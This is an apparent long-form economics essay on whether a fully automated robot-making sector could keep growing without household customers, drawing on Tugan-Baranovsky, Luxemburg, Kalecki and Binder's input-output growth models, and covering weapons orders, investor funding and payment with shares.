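A universal basic income would help firms in the layoff trap sell more, but it would not change how many workers they replace, since every firm would get the extra sales whether or not it automated. A tax on profits would not change their decision either, because the choice that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. Giving workers part of the profits would reduce replacement slightly. With seven firms, even giving them all the profits would lower the share of workers replaced only from 65 to 61 percent.

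Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend a tax on each job that a firm automates. If there are many firms, a tax of $35 per job would make them stop after automating 35 percent of jobs. This would protect the wages of the robot makers' customers but also halve what a factory saves by replacing a worker, from $70 to $35. Robot makers would probably sell fewer robots to factories and more of other things to households.

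#### When buyers already have enough

None of these transfers can make people want more goods. If everyone already owned all the robots and houses they had a use for, the sales increases in the table would shrink toward zero. In Song's model, a transfer then only changes who gets the land and other scarce things. If the recipients care more about land than the people who paid do, the price of land rises, which would also make factory sites more expensive.

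Transfers would add the most demand early on, while billions of people still lack things the sector could make. Many of those people live in countries without robot factories or valuable mines. A national wealth fund in the United States or China would do little for them, so the largest group of potential customers would depend on foreign aid, loans or whatever their own countries could sell.

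## Growth without final consumers: investors, states and the sector itself as buyers

Robot makers can sell to other firms, investors and governments as well as to households. A steel mill buys robots and a robot maker buys steel, and neither purchase depends directly on how many robots households can use. If automated firms could keep selling to these other buyers, the sector might keep growing even after people have enough goods.

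### Machines that build machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from the Russian Empire, argued in a 1901 book on English commercial crises that industry could be its own market. Burlamaqui recounts in *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (2025) that Joseph Schumpeter and John Maynard Keynes later praised him as a pioneer of business-cycle theory.

Tugan-Baranovsky borrowed a method from Karl Marx, who had divided an economy into groups of industries and checked whether each group could sell everything it made. The table shows the value of the output of Tugan-Baranovsky's three groups, in arbitrary units.

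| Product | Owners spend all their profits | Owners reinvest half, year 1 | Owners reinvest half, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and materials | 1,440 | 1,680 | 1,960 |
| Goods for workers | 720 | 840 | 980 |
| Goods for owners | 720 | 360 | 420 |
| Total | 2,880 | 2,880 | 3,360 |

When the owners start reinvesting half of their profits, they buy 360 fewer units of consumer goods. Industry makes 240 more units of machines and materials instead, and 120 more units of goods for workers. Nothing goes unsold. The machines and materials from year 1 are exactly what the three groups use up in year 2, when they produce a sixth more of everything. (To keep the arithmetic simple, machines last only one year.)

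He concluded that total demand does not depend on how much people consume, as long as industries expand in the right proportions. He imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one, in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. That worker would keep all the machines running, and industry would produce coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the deposits ran out. Binder's fastest-growing economy is much the same, except that robots replace the last worker too.

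Von Neumann's growth model, which Binder applies, makes the idea precise. In *Von Neumann's growth model*, De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi (2012) studied large versions with randomly chosen production methods. When there are many methods to choose from, growth at the maximum rate uses only a few of them, and almost every good goes back into production, leaving little for anyone to consume.

But the model has no outside suppliers, so every input must come from the previous year's production. If *ρ* is the factor by which the economy grows each year, every good must satisfy

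output of the good ≥ *ρ* × amount of the good that production uses

If every production method needs some copper and none produces it, copper output is zero and no *ρ* above zero satisfies the condition. Land is slightly different because a factory site is still there at the end of the year. Its output equals its use, so *ρ* can be at most 1, which means no growth. Binder's calculation avoids this problem because its capital tables cover equipment and structures but not land.

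Tugan-Baranovsky had noticed the exception himself. He wrote that England needed foreign customers because it bought foreign goods and could not pay for them without exports. An automated sector that buys copper and land from outside likewise has to sell to outsiders to pay for them.

### Luxemburg's objection

The Polish-German socialist Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), accused Tugan-Baranovsky of mistaking an exercise on paper for proof of how real economies behave. She asked for whose sake production was growing. The coal industry expands to supply the iron industry, which expands to supply the machine industry, and so on in a circle. Luxemburg called this an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air" and did not believe owners would build ever more machines just to build more machines. In her view, they could keep expanding only if they found buyers outside the capitalist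 economy, such as peasants and colonies. She also counted government weapons orders among these markets.

Luxemburg also objected that industries in Marx's example used a constant amount of machinery per worker. She recalculated it with machinery rising from five to eight times the wage bill over four years. By the fourth year, industry was 88 units short of machines and materials and had 88 units of consumer goods it could not sell. This happened because she let each group of industries invest only in itself. If owners could move their money from consumer goods to machinery, the shortage and the surplus would both shrink.

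Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik who disagreed with Luxemburg on most of this, also rejected the idea of producing coal and iron only to make more coal and iron. He argued that this would be useless, and that new machines eventually go to textile mills and breweries, which make more cloth and beer that somebody has to buy. Such production may be useless, but it can still continue for as long as somebody wants to pay for it.

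### Kalecki's answer to both

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki judged the dispute in a 1967 essay, collected in the *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki* (1991). He thought both writers had argued badly but still seen something important.

Tugan-Baranovsky mistakenly assumed that "what may happen is actually happening". Enough investment can always make up for weak consumption, but he never explained why owners would invest that much. Kalecki gives an example of an economy that grows by 4 percent a year. Each year 3 percent of its capital wears out, so owners have to invest 7 percent of the value of their capital to sustain that growth. If they invest only 6 percent, orders for new machines fall by a seventh. The machine makers then lay off workers, who buy less, and the resulting glut leads owners to invest even less. Kalecki saw nothing in this economy that would bring back the 4 percent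 growth.

An automated sector would be more exposed to such a change of mind, because far more of its output consists of new machines. With the same rate of wear, a sector that doubles every year invests 103 percent of the value of its capital. If its owners decided to expand it by 50 percent a year instead, they would need to invest only 53 percent, and orders for machines would be almost 50 percent lower than planned. No workers would lose their jobs, but many machine factories would stand idle, and their owners would have little reason to order more equipment.

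As long as firms keep investing, though, the money they spend returns to them as revenue. In Kalecki's theory, workers spend all their wages, and owners as a group receive as profit whatever they spend on investment and consumption. If a steelmaker buys $1 billion worth of robots and the robot maker buys $1 billion worth of steel, each has $1 billion in revenue without selling anything to a household. Each firm's revenue depends on the other continuing to expand.

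Kalecki thought new technology could maintain this willingness, since a firm that invests today has an advantage over one that invested yesterday. Rapid improvements in robots might have that effect. But he saw no reason innovation should produce exactly enough investment to keep every factory busy.

Luxemburg's mistake was to treat owners as though they decided together. Kalecki wrote that they "do many things as a class" but do not invest as one, and that if they did, they might do it just as Tugan-Baranovsky described. This suggests that a single company or government in control of the whole automated sector could keep it expanding more easily than thousands of separate firms could, because it would not have to worry about whether the steel mills would still buy robots next year.

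Kalecki also corrected Luxemburg's account of outside markets. Exports absorb a country's surplus only if they exceed its imports, because imported goods compete for the same customers. A country can export more than it imports only by lending to its customers or buying their assets. The automated sector has almost the reverse problem. It can use its own surplus to build factories, and it exports in order to import copper, so what matters is its total exports rather than its exports minus its imports.

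Later readers have disagreed about what Luxemburg meant. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) presents her as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption, which would bring her much closer to Kalecki.

### How an economy could shift from consumer goods to machinery

The modern version of the claim appears in a 2025 blog essay, *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*. It points out that past investment-based booms all ended, and attributes this to investment no longer yielding returns. The essay argues that consumers mattered because they used new products to become more productive. Cars, for example, made people more mobile and therefore more productive in every other industry. If AI could play this role, AI-run companies might trade mainly with one another and eventually dwarf the consumer market. The essay explains how these companies' productivity could keep rising, but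 not how they would pay a landowner who wants none of their products.

Binder calculated how long it would take to turn the present American economy into one that mostly builds machines. The United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery for rapid growth, which is Luxemburg's mismatch on a large scale. Binder's model has 71 industries and an imaginary planner who decides at each moment how much each existing factory produces and where to build new ones. The planner cannot let consumption fall below its present level. Trade continues as before, but every additional input has to come from American industry.

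Binder considers energy output the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything requires energy and power plants are slow to build. The table shows how many years energy output takes to double if every plant runs around the clock except for normal downtime.

| Share of output reinvested | New plants start at once | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
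| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible. The next doubling is much faster because the economy by then has most of the machinery industries it needs. It takes only 2.3 years if half of output is reinvested and plants start after half a year.

Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up the first doubling, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. About 30 percent of output could therefore go to people in the early years without slowing growth. An automated sector that had to sell some goods to pay for copper might lose little growth at this stage. Later, when it can turn almost any extra output into new factories, the same sales would slow its growth more.

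The planner also provides an answer to Luxemburg's question, which is that building machines to make more machines can make sense if somebody wants what they eventually produce. The turnpike theorem, a mathematical result, shows that over a long enough period, the best way to end up with a large amount of almost any product is to build machines first and switch to the product near the end. Someone who wanted a million houses in 15 years would spend most of that time building steel mills and robot factories.

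Real factories have many owners and no planner, so they would switch only if prices made it worthwhile. Binder expects the investors to create this incentive by bidding for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would restart because their products had become more valuable, and more people might work in factories than before, at least during the boom.

During an investment boom, a robot maker would easily find customers, but they would be other investors, buying because they expected to sell something later. The boom would also make copper and bearings more expensive. It would solve the sector's demand problem only while investors remained confident.

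### Why owners might keep expanding

Readers of Binder's first post argued about what would motivate the owners. One reader replied to the commenter who had asked who would buy a car every other day, and compared the situation to the video game *Factorio*, in which the player builds ever larger automated factories on an alien planet. The planet's native creatures don't have to want the factories' products. If they live on a resource the player needs, the player can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them.

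The first commenter had assumed that people would stay in control of the economy, and asked whether those in charge of AI would start building structures around the sun. The other reader gave two reasons for unlimited expansion. Owners might compete economically or militarily, or they might want to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion. There is no limit to what such projects can cost. The first commenter accepted that these scenarios were possible but called them very specific, not the normal continuation of today's economy.

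Competition does not seem that unusual. Binder imagines two countries of equal size whose economies can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about 2.2 times the output of the second after two years, and more than seven times after five. A country that fears its neighbor may feel it has to keep up, even if its citizens would prefer more houses. Companies that compete for customers face the same pressure.

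However, competition can't keep companies expanding indefinitely without customers. Chinese solar manufacturers kept expanding to protect their market share, and most of them ended up losing money. A company that can't pay for inputs such as copper has to stop. A government can continue for longer because it can tax, borrow or take what it needs.

Huge projects are also less certain than competition. A government or a very rich owner might want a city on Mars, which could use any number of robots. But the project would bring in no revenue, so whoever funded it would have to pay for the copper in the robots with money from another source.

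### Governments as buyers of weapons

The military is the most obvious government customer. War planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making weapons. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in everything from artillery shells to drones. Kalecki wrote in 1967 that government orders for arms already played a decisive role in American capitalism.

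He also explained why it matters how governments pay for the goods. If they tax workers, the workers buy less, and total demand stays the same. If they borrow, the owners of industry in effect lend them the money to buy industry's own surplus. If they tax profits, the goods are still sold, but the owners are no richer.

Suppose the government buys $100 worth of drones from an automated sector, with the same figures as in the earlier example of household spending. The sector's input costs are 30 percent of the price, workers' spending eventually returns $73 of every $100 to the sector, and wealthy landowners' spending returns $16.

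| Where the government gets the $100 | Change in the sector's sales | Change in what it has left for expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on workers | +$27 | +$19 |
| Taxes on wealthy landowners | +$84 | +$59 |
| Borrowed savings that nobody would have invested | +$100 | +$70 |
| Taxes on the sector's profits | +$100 | −$30 |

Military orders help the sector most when the money would otherwise have gone to something the sector does not sell, or would not have been spent. They slow its growth if the sector itself pays for them. Building drones also uses factory capacity that could have built more factories, although a government at war may accept that.

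A government that pays with money from the human-run economy also has a limited budget. Suppose it starts by spending 3 percent of national income on drones and doubles its orders every year. After about five years, the orders would equal the whole national income. Military demand is never satisfied the way demand for cars is, because each side wants more drones than the other, but this rivalry does not give either government more money to spend.

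A government that controlled both the factories and the mines could escape this limit by assigning copper to the robot makers without a sale. In an essay, Kalecki and Tadeusz Kowalik described the economies of wartime Europe as largely "centrally controlled capitalism". Binder notes that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once they no longer need workers to run it.

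Such a government would have little need for its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. Binder compares it to states that live off oil and can ignore their people. This kind of industrial explosion could continue with hardly any consumer demand, but a country without its own copper would still have to buy it abroad or seize it.

### When investors pay for the inputs

A sector with too few customers can also pay its suppliers with investors' money. Binder's simplest model shows how little of this money is needed if the sector can soon make everything itself. Let *f* be the fraction of national income that investors put into the sector each year, *Y* the national income, which stays constant, and *g* the rate at which the sector grows by reinvesting its own output. The sector starts with nothing, and its capital *K* grows each year by *g* × *K* from its own production plus *f* × *Y* from investors.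 After *t* years it has

*K* = (*f* × *Y* / *g*) × (e^(*g* × *t*) − 1)

If the sector needs *v* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it produces as much as the original economy when *K* reaches *v* × *Y*. Total output has then doubled, which takes

*T* = ln(1 + *g* × *v* / *f*) / *g*

years. With a growth rate of 0.6 and $3 of capital per dollar of output, *T* is 4.5 years if investors put in 13 percent of national income, and 12.5 years if they put in 0.1 percent. Binder reports about five and about twelve years. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only seven or eight years.

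The result changes if the sector always has to buy some inputs from outside. Suppose these inputs cost 30 percent of the value of its output and only investors' money pays for them. If investors provide 13 percent of national income a year, the sector can grow to at most 43 percent of the size of the original economy. If they provide 0.1 percent, the limit is a third of one percent. Lowering the input share to 10 percent triples both limits.

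Investors could increase their payments as the sector grew. If they started with 0.1 percent of national income and doubled the amount every year, they would reach 13 percent after seven years. Binder treats 13 percent as a rough maximum, because it is what Americans now invest in all equipment and buildings, including homes. Outside money could therefore pay for rapid growth for quite a long time, but not indefinitely.

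Investment in the sector could also leave it with fewer customers. One of Binder's readers worried that such profitable investments would raise interest rates just as people were losing their jobs and needed to refinance their debts. Families in that position would be unlikely to buy household robots.

OpenAI already pays for its inputs in this way. The Next Web, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put the company's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, on revenue of $10 billion. By this measure its costs were $20.9 billion, so customers covered 48 percent of them and the rest had to come from investors or from cash raised earlier. At that rate, the loss would be about $44 billion a year, or roughly 0.14 percent of American GDP, which is slightly more than the smaller of the two amounts in Binder's model.

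This shows that investors will cover very large losses when they expect a company to dominate an important market, but not that they would do so without expecting any customers. They are paying for OpenAI's computing because they believe people and businesses will later spend much more on AI. If an investor puts $1 billion into a robot maker and expects the money to double every year, the stake has to be worth about $1 trillion after ten years, which means somebody must then be willing to give $1 trillion worth of other things for it.

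### What suppliers would accept as payment

The sector can reinvest its robots instead of selling them only to get inputs that it makes itself. A robot maker that owns steel mills can use its robots to make more steel, but it cannot get copper that belongs to someone else this way.

Like copper and land, advanced computer chips may stay out of the sector's reach for years. One of Binder's readers suggested that chips might become the main obstacle, because the chip industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted this, since chips are a small part of the machinery an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail. Even with plenty of steel, a sector without its own chip factories would have to buy chips from the few companies that make them.

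Suppliers would accept some machines as payment. A copper mine that has to double its output needs more trucks, drills and robots, and the automated sector can provide them. If, for example, $60 of every $100 worth of copper covers the cost of mining and $40 goes to the owner of the deposit, the sector could pay the $60 in equipment for as long as the mine kept growing. The other $40 is the owner's income, and an owner who already has enough robots will want something else. As machines make mining cheaper, the owner's share may become most of the price.

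If the owner wants dollars, the sector first has to get them from somebody outside it, by selling goods or by borrowing.

It could also offer shares or bonds, which are claims on its future output. If the robot makers paid for all their inputs this way, starting with $600 million and doubling the amount every year, they would have issued claims worth $614 billion after ten years, not counting interest. After 20 years they would have issued about $630 trillion, more than five times the world's present yearly output.

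There would be far more machines behind those claims by then, but the machines would be valuable to the holders only if they could produce something the holders wanted or could trade. If most holders exchanged their shares for houses and medical care, the sector would have to start producing these on a large scale and would grow more slowly. If they wanted land instead, they would mostly bid up its price. Claims work well as payment when suppliers expect to want more machine-made goods later, for example because the sector will have invented better ones. Paying with claims then postpones the sale to a final consumer, perhaps by many years.

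Not everyone who holds shares wants to exchange them for goods. Some very rich people keep building up their fortunes after they have bought everything they want, because they enjoy the influence or the competition. A mining magnate might accept shares as payment indefinitely because they bring a say in how the sector is run, and a small country might trade its copper for military protection. Neither is a final consumer, but both expect something they value in return. Influence is also harder to produce in quantity than robots, since doubling the number of voting shares does not give the shareholders twice as much control.

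Claims also depend on other people respecting them. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* points out that share ownership rests on human agreement, and that even the winners of an AI-run economy might lose their position if this agreement broke down. A mine owner who has delivered copper for ten years in exchange for shares relies on courts and governments to enforce that ownership. If the automated sector or the state that controls it no longer needed the mine owner's cooperation, it could keep the copper and cancel the shares.
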